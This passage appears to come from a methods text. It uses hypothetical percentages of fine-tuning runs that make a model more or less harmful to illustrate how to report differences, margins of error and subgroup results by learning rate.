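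Suppose that 44% of the runs make the model at least 2 points more harmful, 26% make it at least 2 points less harmful, and 30% count as unchanged. The gap of 18 percentage points exceeds its margin of error, which is at most 15 percentage points. Suppose also that among runs with learning rates below 10⁻⁴, 31% make the model more harmful and 33% make it less harmful, while harm remains more common than improvement in all the other alternatives. The team could then report that harm was more common than improvement for adapters trained on publicly named datasets with learning rates up to 3 × 10⁻⁴, but not for the lower learning rates alone. Another team that considers the higher rates unrealistic could use the second pair of figures without repeating the experiment.
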